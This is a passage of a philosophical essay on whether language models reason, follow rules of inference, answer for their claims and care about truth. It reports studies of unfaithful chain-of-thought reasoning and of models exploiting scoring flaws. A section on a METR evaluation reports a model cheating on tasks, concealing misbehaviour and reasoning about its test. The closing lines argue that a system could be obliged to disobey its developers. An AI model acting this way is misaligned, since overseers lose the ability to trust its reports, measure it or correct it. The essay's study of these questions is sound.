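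*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports tests of whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on problems with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

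Like the woman who cited moral arguments for avoiding pepperoni, these models gave reasons that weren't the real ones. They weren't necessarily hiding anything. When people explain their choices, they also leave out causes they haven't noticed, and a model may be unable to detect that a hint affected its answer.

The written steps can also improve a model's answers without being reasons for them. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) mentions a study in which models did better on certain tasks after writing chains of thought that made no sense. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes another in which meaningless filler worked as well as written reasoning on a task the model couldn't do without one or the other. Producing extra text gives a model more computation before it answers, and sometimes that alone seems to be enough to improve the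 answer.

But most of the hints in Anthropic's experiment were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried more complicated hints. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, it almost always wrote down enough of the steps for a reader to see what it was doing. We would expect this if the text serves as working memory. Someone multiplying 4,738 by 2,961 on paper depends on the figures she writes, whereas someone asked for 9 × 6 can say "54" and make up an explanation afterwards.

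Whether the chain of thought is the basis of the answer depends on the problem. In a long derivation that the model can't do in one go, the later steps probably depend on the earlier ones. We can test this by changing a line in the middle and seeing whether the conclusion changes to fit. For an easy question, the text may be an explanation of an answer the model would have given anyway. Even where the steps produce the answer, the example of the man with the stained shirt shows that causing an answer isn't enough to make them reasons for it.

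### Recognising mistakes

A proof checker conforms to its rules by construction, so it can go wrong only if a programmer has made a mistake or the hardware fails. In the 1990s, for example, a fault in Intel's Pentium chips made them get some divisions wrong. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault when his calculations with prime numbers gave incorrect results. A proof checker can reject lines in the proofs it is given, but it cannot detect when its own rules have been misapplied, and it does not repair the proofs it rejects.

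Language models make many more mistakes and can recognise some of them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often used an invalid step in a proof and then rejected the same step when asked about it separately. They call this epistemic instability and propose an Epistemic Stability Index to measure how well a model's outputs on related tasks agree, such as the steps it uses in proofs and its separate judgements about what follows from what. For example, a model is unstable if it uses the step "if P then Q, and Q, so P" in a proof but calls it invalid when asked. If it called the step valid, it would be wrong but consistent. Even the best models tested were highly unstable, including some that did well on the individual tasks.

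These may have been slips, like forgetting to carry. People also write steps in a long proof that they would reject on a second look. But a careful student checks for mistakes as she writes, so she sometimes stops and crosses a line out. If a model's ability to judge a step has no effect on the steps it writes, that ability isn't guiding them, however good it is. Models may also be poor judges of their own reliability. In one ProofGrid task, where they had to fill gaps in proofs and say how confident they were, many were much too confident.

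Philosophers disagree about whether language models correct themselves. In *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, Janović and Babič (2026) follow Paul Horwich, who suggested that a speaker who implicitly follows a rule for using a word may have to be able to correct herself by acting against her first inclination, though he had doubts about this requirement. Janović and Babič think chatbots largely fail this test because they revise their output only when someone prompts them to. Kempt and Lavie disagree, pointing out that reasoning models test different routes to an answer, find errors in what they have written and start again before the user sees anything.

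Kempt and Lavie seem right that models correct themselves without being prompted. But a model might write "wait, that's wrong" because such phrases are common in texts where people reason aloud, or because the previous step was invalid. We could test this by inserting errors at random into a chain of thought and checking whether corrections follow the errors or are spread evenly through the text. Training makes the second explanation more plausible for reasoning models, since it rewards correct answers, and corrections in the wrong places don't lead to them.

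### Proofs written by machines

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that greater reliability wouldn't make a model's proofs a source of mathematical justification, even if mathematicians stopped worrying about models' mistakes.

Tanswell and Berg use a version of Kripke's puzzle to argue that a model's past success can't make us certain about the next case. A model learns from finitely many examples, so however often it has used a concept correctly, it may have learned one that differs from ours somewhere we haven't looked. For example, they imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5. They don't ask what makes it true that the model follows one rule and not another, and in fact they assume that models don't follow rules.

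Tanswell and Berg don't think being almost certain of a result is enough to justify it mathematically. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, is a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. Each round does a calculation with a randomly chosen number. A number that isn't prime passes a round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 20 rounds with probability at most (1/4)²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Plenty of published proofs are more likely than that to contain a mistake, yet mathematicians don't count 20 successful rounds as a proof. So mathematical justification must involve something besides reliability, and Tanswell and Berg conclude that greater reliability won't supply it.

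One objection is that human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way and are easily corrected when they do. Models, they say, are more like an alien intelligence, and we already know that they behave in strange and unpredictable ways. This reply is reasonable for models that do behave that way, but the argument is supposed to apply to models however reliable they are. If a model had agreed with mathematicians for decades, we would no longer have evidence that it is prone to strange behaviour. Only the general sceptical worry would remain, and that applies to people too.

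Tanswell and Berg think people would find it harder to check a model's proofs than each other's. Referees often look at the overall idea of a proof and the places where people usually go wrong, but a model can go wrong anywhere, in fluent and confident prose. The rarer the mistakes become, the harder it is to stay alert for them. Tanswell and Berg compare the mathematician to a driver who has to watch a self-driving car all day in case it makes a mistake.

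A better reply is to use a proof checker. Tanswell and Berg answer that a model may mistranslate an ordinary proof into the checker's language, in which case the checker would have approved a proof of something else. This is a real danger when the model translates everything, but a mathematician can write the theorem in the checker's language herself and ask the model only for a proof. It then doesn't matter if the model uses bizarre concepts, because the checker will reject a proof that treats 2 + 2 as 5, even on line 1,389. She only has to make sure that she stated the theorem she meant and that the proof uses no extra axioms. For a theorem about prime numbers, that might take her a minute. It is much harder when the theorem relies on pages of new definitions, so Tanswell and Berg's worry about translation still applies in those cases.

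We might also question how much depends on the word "mathematical". According to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), whether a machine's answer counts as knowledge depends on its reliability and justification, and humans no longer have to be the only producers of mathematical knowledge. Tanswell and Berg accept that someone can be very well justified in believing a theorem without having a proof, for example because an expert told her. So they could agree that we know many theorems from machines and deny only that we know them in the same way as a mathematician who has followed the proof.

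Such a mathematician has understanding, which a proof checker's certificate doesn't provide. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts a flood of obscure machine-made proofs, many of which proof assistants will certify even though they may leave nobody understanding why the theorem is true. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that many of the recent AI-generated results on famous problems are correct, but argues that we should also judge them by whether they deepen understanding. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that if correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable, it is unclear how much a machine achieves by reliably producing correct proofs.

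*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of theorems from Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which earlier results each proof relies on, and finds that AI has a distinctive style. This needn't mean that AI follows different rules of inference, since the same rules can be used to prove a theorem from different earlier results.

A proof checker also makes a model's success harder to interpret. If a model proposes 10,000 proofs and the checker rejects all but one, the checker guarantees that the remaining proof is valid, but the model might have been guessing. To learn whether the model follows rules of inference, we also have to look at the 9,999 rejected attempts.

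### Do models reason?

Højer thinks that they don't, at least if reasoning means thinking in a logical and systematic way. He describes a language model as a function that takes a limited stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training makes these probabilities resemble those in the data, and nothing in training forces them to respect logic. He proposes to measure how closely they respect it anyway. For a rule such as modus ponens, a model should satisfy

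P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

whenever y follows from x by the rule. The smaller δ is, the more reliably the model draws the conclusion. Changing the text in a way that preserves the logic should also change the model's probabilities by no more than some small amount ε. GPT-4o's 22-point drop, when the content went from ordinary to offensive, is the sort of failure that ε is meant to capture.

These are good measures, but Højer's argument also applies to a proof checker, which takes a limited stretch of text and returns a probability, always 0 or 1, for each possible output. Since his description fits a machine that applies modus ponens without exception, it can't show that a system isn't applying rules. To show that, we have to look at how the system arrives at the probabilities, as the studies of clock arithmetic and syllogisms did.

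Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a similar conclusion about inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They think models produce plausible explanations because people's writing is full of them, and that models don't test these explanations against reality. A reasoner would check whether the sprinkler was on. Models that can run programs or search the web do something like this, but Floridi and colleagues say that needing another system supports their conclusion. That seems too strict, since people also use tools such as thermometers to check their explanations. More seriously, Floridi and colleagues infer what models do largely from the fact that models predict tokens, which is close to the redescription fallacy.

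Kempt and Lavie answer yes. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that a system can have this ability just by imitating how people think aloud, without understanding anything, much as people use learned shortcuts without grasping why they work. They accept that the resulting reasoning is brittle. This definition makes it hard to deny that models reason, but it also makes the answer less interesting, because a system could reason in this sense without any of the features that made philosophers think reasoning involves norms.

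Millière and Buckner leave the question open, which seems most sensible because the answer depends on which account of rule-following or inference we apply.

On a functionalist account, whether a language model follows a rule of inference depends on its internal organisation. Some models probably follow some rules of inference, because they have circuits that work regardless of content. They also have circuits that interfere with these, so the rule that best describes a model's overall behaviour may be more complicated than any rule in a logic textbook. If Kripke is right, a model's circuits don't determine which rule it is following, but the same is true of human neurons.

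If rule-following is a matter of agreeing with other people, then whether a language model follows rules depends on us. Mathematicians who rely on a model's proofs and correct its mistakes are treating it much as they treat a colleague. Tanswell and Berg argue that they shouldn't. On this account, their argument is about whether to grant models the status of rule-followers, not whether models already have it.

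Language models easily count as pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, as Janović and Babič agree, but it is harder to say which pattern governs them. In most of what people write, the conclusions are both believable and supported by the premises, so training on it may strengthen a tendency to accept believable conclusions as well as a tendency to accept conclusions that follow from the premises. We would expect content effects if training strengthened both tendencies.

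On Millikan's account, any purpose a model has depends on why training kept the weights it did. If a program checks every line of a model's proofs and rewards only valid ones, training kept those weights because they produced valid proofs, and the model may well have acquired the purpose of conforming to modus ponens. If people reward answers that look right to them, the model may have acquired the purpose of producing answers that look right to people. Millière and Buckner report an argument that training on people's preferences can select for representing the world accurately, because people prefer true answers. This argument works only as far as people can tell which answers are true. It also doesn't settle whether adjusting weights is enough like natural selection to give a model purposes at all.

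Pettit's account is harder to satisfy. He thinks a rule-follower tries to get things right and tries harder when something suggests that she has failed. A reasoning model that finds a mistake and starts again at least looks like this. But a model that writes a step it would reject if asked about it isn't monitoring itself closely, and nobody has shown that any model has the concept of a standard it could fail to meet.

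Even the undemanding accounts of inference require something to infer from, such as beliefs. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's answers often change with the wording of the question, which makes it doubtful that it has stable beliefs. A model that lacks beliefs or anything like them may conform to rules of inference, and even follow them, without inferring anything.

Boghossian's taking condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose we apply it to machines, which he sets aside, and allow that a model takes a step's premises to support its conclusion if it calls the step valid. The unstable models in ProofGrid still fail the condition whenever they write a step that they would call invalid. They can judge whether the premises support the conclusion, but in those cases they draw the conclusion without using that judgement.

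## Does reasoning well require caring about the truth or answering for one's claims?

Some philosophers think that a reasoner has to answer for her claims, and others that she has to care whether they are true. A person can meet one requirement without the other. A bored witness under oath has to answer for her evidence even if she doesn't care whether it is right. A hermit who keeps weather records may want them to be right even though nobody will ever hold him to them. If a mathematician used a step in a proof that she had called invalid a minute earlier, her colleagues would ask her to explain herself, and she would probably be embarrassed. Nobody expects a language model to be embarrassed when it does the same thing, and it's unclear whether it owes anyone an explanation.

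### Commitment and entitlement

Robert Brandom, a philosopher who developed Sellars's ideas, thinks that asserting something means taking on responsibilities. As Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap*, someone who claims that an object is wholly copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is wholly aluminium. An object can't be wholly both, but a person can claim that it is, and Brandom says she would be wrong to. He thinks this norm is part of meaning, so that nobody understands "copper" without grasping what she ought to conclude from calling something copper and what that rules out.

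A speaker is entitled to a claim if she can defend it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad also draws on Brandom's distinction between the commitments a speaker acknowledges and those that follow from what she has said, whether or not she has noticed. Other people keep track of both kinds, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game.

Suppose Priya is selling a frying pan and tells Ben that it is solid copper. Ben remembers her saying that she keeps it on a magnetic strip on the kitchen wall. Copper doesn't stick to magnets, so he points out that the two claims can't both be true. Priya is now committed to both but can't be entitled to both. She can defend her claim about the copper by taking back her remark about the strip, if she was thinking of another pan. She can deny that the claims conflict, perhaps because the strip has a hook. Or she can withdraw her claim that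 the pan is copper. Logic doesn't determine which she should do, just as it didn't determine which premise Maya should drop.

Suppose Priya scratches the base, finds steel and withdraws her claim that the pan is copper. Her withdrawal affects other people too. If Ben has told his sister that the pan is copper, he no longer has any basis for saying so, and he should let her know. If Priya advertises the pan as solid copper next week, he can remind her that she withdrew the claim. If he has already paid, Priya owes him a refund.

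A shop could have a language model answer Ben instead. The model could describe the pan, agree that the two claims conflict, suggest a sensible explanation and explicitly withdraw the mistaken claim. It would probably stick to the correction for the rest of the conversation. But it might tell the next customer that the pan is solid copper, unless the shop corrected the listing or gave the model a memory of the exchange. The shop would also have to pay the refund. So a model can, at least sometimes, recognise and repair a conflict, but a person or an organisation has to compensate for the loss and often has to keep the correction in force.

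### Who answers for a machine's claims?

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't make claims. They accept Brandom's view that a speaker is responsible for what she asserts, and add the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. They think machines can't be responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of remorse and punishment, and we couldn't tell whether something without an expressive face and body felt remorse. But they point out that their argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

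They call the result the "testimony gap", by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine causes harm and nobody seems responsible. In their view, a machine's output can justify a belief only if some person accepts responsibility for it. We seldom notice this because somebody, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the machine. If a doctor relies on a diagnostic program and someone disputes the diagnosis, citing the program may excuse her but doesn't justify the diagnosis.

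Brandom's example of a trained parrot helps explain the difference between output and testimony. The parrot squawks "that is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. When a person says the same words, the listener can use the claim itself as a premise, and not just the fact that someone said it. The speaker has applied a concept, so he is committed to the thing being coloured and not green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks.

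But this difference may not matter much to the listener. If she has seen the parrot get hundreds of colours right, she can infer that the thing in front of it is coloured and isn't green. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is now vouching for the parrot and is to blame if it is wrong. That seems right, but it only establishes who is responsible for her belief. How well supported the belief is depends on the parrot's record.

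Answering for a claim also requires much less than being a full moral agent. Courts hear evidence from children who are too young to be prosecuted. If a six-year-old says that the car was red, the testimony is hers, not her parents'. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she can already feel ashamed of a fib and is growing into full responsibility. But if people can answer for their claims to different degrees, showing that machines aren't full moral agents doesn't immediately show that they can't answer for their claims at all.

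Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also follows Brandom, but bases the argument on social position rather than on anything machines lack inside. When people talk to language models, only the people enforce standards of correctness, bear the consequences and decide what an output counts for. Undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction each other. Fenoglio therefore thinks that no behaviour could show that a model had undertaken a commitment, and that more capable models are no closer to doing so. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

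On this view, answerability is a position, like that of a notary. A notary who retires may read documents as carefully as before, but her signature no longer certifies them. If models lack only this kind of position, that is no evidence of how well they reason, although the people who rely on them still need to know who will be held responsible for their mistakes.

### Can training hold a model to account?

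Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give a more favourable account of models in Brandom's terms. They think that people already sanction models during training. To train a model on people's rankings of answers, developers often first train a second program, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of r₁ and the other a score of r₂, training minimises the average of

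−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa compare negative feedback to the sanctions a community uses to enforce its norms. They conclude that the practice models share with people determines which of a model's outputs are correct.

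But a parrot's trainer also withholds seeds after a wrong answer, and Brandom doesn't think this gives the parrot any commitments. The formula contains only people's preferences. Arai and Tsugawa point out that if we replaced every "apples are red" in a model's training data with "apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably say so too. They accept that truth, for language models, is therefore a matter of consensus. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary view that the model would be wrong about apples. A model also usually can't dispute a low rating the way Priya could dispute Ben's objection. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models count as "sapient", Brandom's term for creatures that use concepts in reasoning.

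Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguished conforming to norms from participating in them. The ability to dispute a norm is central to participating. If you call my large tabby cat a tiger, I can correct you, and you can defend yourself or ask who says so. Some of these disputes reach the courts, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. Schlangen thought that the language systems of 2022 only conformed to norms, and that organisations using them had to take on their commitments because the systems couldn't suffer the consequences. Chatbots can now argue at length about how a word should be used, so they come closer to participating in norms, but they still can't suffer the consequences of what they say.

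Muhammad tested whether a model would revise its commitments under pressure. In November 2025, he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It preferred regulation, partly because such companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, comparing the companions to social media. Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found that the companions made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude agreed that this conflicted with its earlier claim and would weaken the case against a ban, but it never said that the claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her view without fully revising its own.

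This verdict seems too harsh, because Muhammad had stipulated the findings without producing any studies. If we asked Priya to suppose that her pan was steel, she should tell us what would follow and keep her claim that it is copper. Muhammad replies to the objection that people hedge too by saying that others can later hold a person to what she said. That is true, but it is again a point about the speaker's position in a practice. A fairer test would give the model real evidence against something it had asserted, then ask related questions and check whether its answers had changed accordingly.

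### Computers that don't give a damn

Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that chatbots can't make assertions because they lack a kind of care. A speaker who tells someone something in the usual way gives proper weight to what the listener wants to know and tries to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude "discursive respect". People engaged in a joint project owe each other respect in return, since otherwise one is taking advantage of the other. We don't owe language models this respect, so Almotahari concludes that they don't have any for us.

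This argument depends on being sure that we owe models nothing, and anyone who thinks models might have discursive respect would probably also think we might owe them something. Almotahari also discusses philosophers who think that machines do make assertions. Two of them, Freiman and Miller, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing either way. Almotahari replies that passengers may learn from the computer as they learn from a clock, without anyone vouching for the information.

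Almotahari's premise about respect is a version of a remark that the philosopher John Haugeland made in a 1979 essay: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Haugeland was writing about what it takes to understand language. One of his examples was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". To see that "it" is the raincoat, a reader has to know what people do with wet raincoats, and the programs of the time handled such sentences badly. But Haugeland thought that this kind of common sense wouldn't be enough, because stories also deal with guilt, folly and self-respect. He thought that only a being that cares about who it is can care about these things, and so only such a being can really read.

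Language models now deal easily with the raincoat. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) thinks that they seem to meet all of Haugeland's conditions for understanding except caring. He explains caring through Martin Heidegger's view that people make sense of the present in light of a past they didn't choose and a future they are trying to bring about. A biologist watching a cell divide, for example, has to attend to what she sees and to the standards of her field, and getting it right matters to her partly because of the scientist she hopes to be. Lemelin thinks care changes everything else a thinker does, and he rejects what he calls "additive" accounts of understanding, which treat care as one more component to attach to a system that otherwise works as before.

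Haugeland's view is hard to test. Suppose a story ends with a boy letting his brother take the blame for a broken window. A model might explain the boy's shame as well as any reader could. Haugeland would still deny that the model had understood the story, but it isn't clear what it would have gotten wrong.

Haugeland's later remarks on science are more helpful because they give caring a specific role. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss what separates science from astrology. A scientific theory rules out some possible experimental results, so the results can conflict with it. Haugeland says that someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, because the effort to resolve them honestly drives research. Scientists usually do this by checking the equipment or adjusting the theory. If the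 conflict persists, they may have to give up the whole theory, which takes a deeper kind of responsibility.

Haugeland was confident that computers couldn't take responsibility of this kind. People can refuse to follow a rule, he said, but a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. This confuses two kinds of instruction, the requests a computer receives and the program it runs. A chatbot that declines a user's request is still running its program exactly, just as a soldier's neurons still work normally when she refuses an order. Haugeland thought it absurd to say that a person who refuses a rule out of conscience is only following a higher-priority one. He may be right, but then we need a way to recognise conscience that doesn't depend on whether the underlying mechanism runs as it should.

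In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith drew on Haugeland and distinguished "reckoning", the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from "judgment". Judgment is careful thought in which the thinker is committed to the world itself and takes responsibility for getting it right. Suppose a satnav calculates the shortest route without error, but the route crosses a bridge that a flood washed away last night. The driver stops because she knows that the map can be wrong and cares whether the bridge is there.

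In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular goal or measurement. He points out that computers used to be people, often women, who did long calculations by hand. Alan Turing's model of computation described how they read, wrote and erased symbols, but not why they took the trouble to get the answers right, whether from love of mathematics or because they had families to support.

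Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could meet this goal by playing a recording of a heartbeat while the patient died. A nurse who heard the recording would rush to the patient, because she cares about the heartbeat only as a sign of how he is doing. We could add a rule against recordings, but Spivak doubts that any list of rules would capture everything the nurse would respond to.

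Spivak expects people to build machines that care, perhaps beginning with one that looks after its own servers. It would have to want the servers to be all right. Failing servers would have to bother it, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. He admits that he doesn't know how to make a machine care in this way. His evidence that current models don't care is mostly that they lose track of the work when he stops supervising them, which isn't very strong evidence, since people who care about their work also lose track of it.

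### Skill without the motive

Ernest Sosa compares a believer to an archer. A shot can hit the target by luck, or it can be skilful and still miss because of a gust of wind. The best shots hit the target because they are skilful. Similarly, Sosa thinks someone knows something when her belief is true because of her competence. The archer needn't love archery, and may only want the prize money. Sosa's view is related to reliabilism, which holds that beliefs are justified if they come from a process that usually produces true ones.

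In his later work, Sosa added that full judgement involves trying to get things right. In his example, someone at the optician's thinks she is only guessing the letters on the bottom line, but gets them right every time. She has a low grade of knowledge, but she hasn't judged what the letters are. Sosa still requires only that a person aim at the truth, which someone can do just to earn a bonus.

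Linda Zagzebski disagrees, arguing in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) that an intellectual virtue, such as open-mindedness, involves both reliable success and a motive that comes from wanting the truth. She later argued that reliability alone can't explain why knowledge is better than mere true belief, just as a good espresso is no better for having come out of a reliable machine. She attributes the added value of knowledge to the believer's motive.

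Her theory fits difficult inquiries better than easy ones. When the lights go out, everyone in the room knows that it is dark, including people who don't care. A chemist who tests drinking water only for the money also seems to know that the water contains lead, because her test is as good as anyone's. So reasoning reliably doesn't require a love of truth.

The chemist's motive matters when her incentives change. If her employer starts paying her per sample, she may begin to skip the second test, whereas a colleague who wanted to find the lead would still do it. The two could have had identical records until then. Knowing someone's motive can therefore help predict whether she will stay reliable when conditions change, even if the motive adds nothing to the results she has already produced.

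Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take a broadly reliabilist approach to AI. They call a system an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals such as gaining information and avoiding error without sustained human input, and can shape what other people know. They set aside whether it has justified beliefs, because they think its effects on others are what matter for ethics and safety. But they want trustworthy systems to be competent and also to behave in epistemically virtuous ways. The chemist shows why this addition is sensible, since her good results didn't reveal what she would do under a different payment scheme.

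### Epistemic care as a pattern of behaviour

We could define a system's epistemic care by its behavior, so that a system has it if it reliably checks its work when nobody rewards checking, abstains when it lacks enough evidence, and corrects its mistakes even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away c points for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. A candidate who wants only points has a threshold for answering, like the doctor's for treating, and here it is c / (1 + c). If c is 3, she will leave a question blank unless she is more than 75 per cent sure. Her caution is no evidence that she cares about the truth, because the scoring already rewards it. If c is 0, she will always guess. A candidate who writes "I don't know" on that exam gives up points to avoid saying something she has no grounds for. (She may also have misread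 the rules, so we would want to see her do it more than once.)

A model rewarded during training for saying "I don't know" may abstain from habit, but the reward alone doesn't show that it lacks concern for the truth. Parents praise children for owning up to mistakes, and we don't usually conclude that the adults those children become have no real concern for honesty. It matters more whether the model still abstains when guessing is rewarded, including in situations unlike those in training.

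A more serious problem is that simple machines can behave in all three ways. An autopilot might compare three sensors, ignore one that disagrees with the other two, and hand control to the pilot if all three disagree. It would then check its readings without a reward, abstain, and correct errors. Yet if ice froze two of the sensors in the same position, the autopilot would ignore the only one that still worked. A good pilot would begin to question the voting system. Epistemic care must therefore also include questioning the checks when there are signs that they no longer track the truth. Spivak's account includes this behaviour, which the autopilot lacks and which we could test for.

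Spivak would want a system to be bothered by its mistakes. A system that kept returning to an unsolved problem, and passed up easy ways of making it merely look solved, would have something that did the same job. Whether this felt like anything to the system might affect what we owed it, but wouldn't affect how trustworthy its inquiries were. Zagzebski could say that the system deserved no credit without a genuine motive, but the pattern of behaviour seems enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the system, provided the pattern extends well beyond the cases anyone has checked. The system still wouldn't answer for its claims in Fenoglio's sense, so someone else would have to.

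### A test that the model could cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited faults in the test or used strategies the task ruled out. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

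The result depended on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

A made-up example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in six, fails honestly in six and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 30 per cent (6/20) if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent (14/20) if it counts as success and 50 per cent (6/12) if the cheating attempts are left out. The same attempts could therefore put tasks of this length beyond the model's time horizon, within it or right at its limit.

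In the attempts where it cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol met the measure without doing what the measure was there to detect, roughly as the computer with the recorded heartbeat did. A system that wanted the task done properly would have solved it or said that it couldn't. Drawing on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had shared, METR also noted a tendency to conceal misbehaviour, which is the opposite of correcting a mistake even when that is to one's disadvantage.

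None of this suggests that the model reasoned badly, since finding a fault in a test can take careful and accurate inference, as inventing a consistent alibi does. If anything, the result shows that a model can use its skill at inference to raise its score as easily as to solve the problem.

The cheating doesn't show that the model aims only at scores. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so in some attempts the model might have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, although this wouldn't explain concealment. A student who copies in a French exam may also be scrupulous in the chemistry laboratory, and similarly, cheating on software tasks is weak evidence of whether the model would admit ignorance when asked about history. METR was mainly measuring what the model could do, not what it was disposed to do. OpenAI also had the right to approve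 METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It thinks OpenAI was right not to train the model against its chain of thought, because that might have taught the model to hide its intentions. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Any test of epistemic care has the same problem. A system that doesn't care about the truth but can tell when it is being tested could behave just like one that does care, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Evaluators would need tests that a model couldn't distinguish from ordinary work, or deep access to a developer's internal systems, which METR says evaluations before release don't usually provide.

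## Does skill at inference bring competence with moral and social norms?

A system could check its work, admit ignorance and correct its mistakes without any idea of how to treat people. It would have epistemic care without the grasp of norms and reasons that normative competence requires. But working out what to do involves inference, so a system that gets better at inference might also get better at seeing what it ought to do.

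### From blame to AI research

Philosophers developed the idea of normative competence to explain who deserves blame. In "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up at his father's side and admires him. As an adult, JoJo has people tortured on a whim. He does what he wants and, on reflection, is glad to be the sort of person who wants it. Wolf still doubted that he was responsible, because his upbringing had left him unable to see that his actions were wrong. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she made responsibility depend on the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them.

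In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace divided competence with moral norms into the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in light of them. Someone with a compulsion to steal might grasp the moral reasons against stealing but be unable to control their behaviour accordingly. Wallace also thought that grasping a moral principle required more than the ability to recite it at suitable moments.

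Some AI researchers use "normative competence" differently. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to discern from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. Earlier work by co-author Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, treats norms as rules that a group maintains by punishing or excluding people who break them. Many of these rules, such as dress codes and ways of greeting people, are arbitrary.

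JoJo might be superb at learning the court's social norms. He would know exactly how low each courtier has to bow and what happens to a man who forgets. A kind visitor might bow to the wrong person and still see at once that the torture was wrong. So skill at inference might help a system learn what a community enforces without helping it see what is right, or the other way round.

### Could a good reasoner discover morality?

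*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) uses an analogy with mathematics to explain why better reasoning might lead to moral insight. A person, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that people and AI systems will agree about them too. A system that reasoned better than we do might also discover moral truths that we have missed.

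Sekatskaya qualifies this argument. Even if there are moral truths, we may not know what they are or how to discover them. Recognising an obligation also doesn't force anyone to meet it, since people can break moral laws, unlike laws of physics. And a system that discovered a conflict between morality and its developers' instructions would have an obligation to disobey them, which wouldn't always please the developers.

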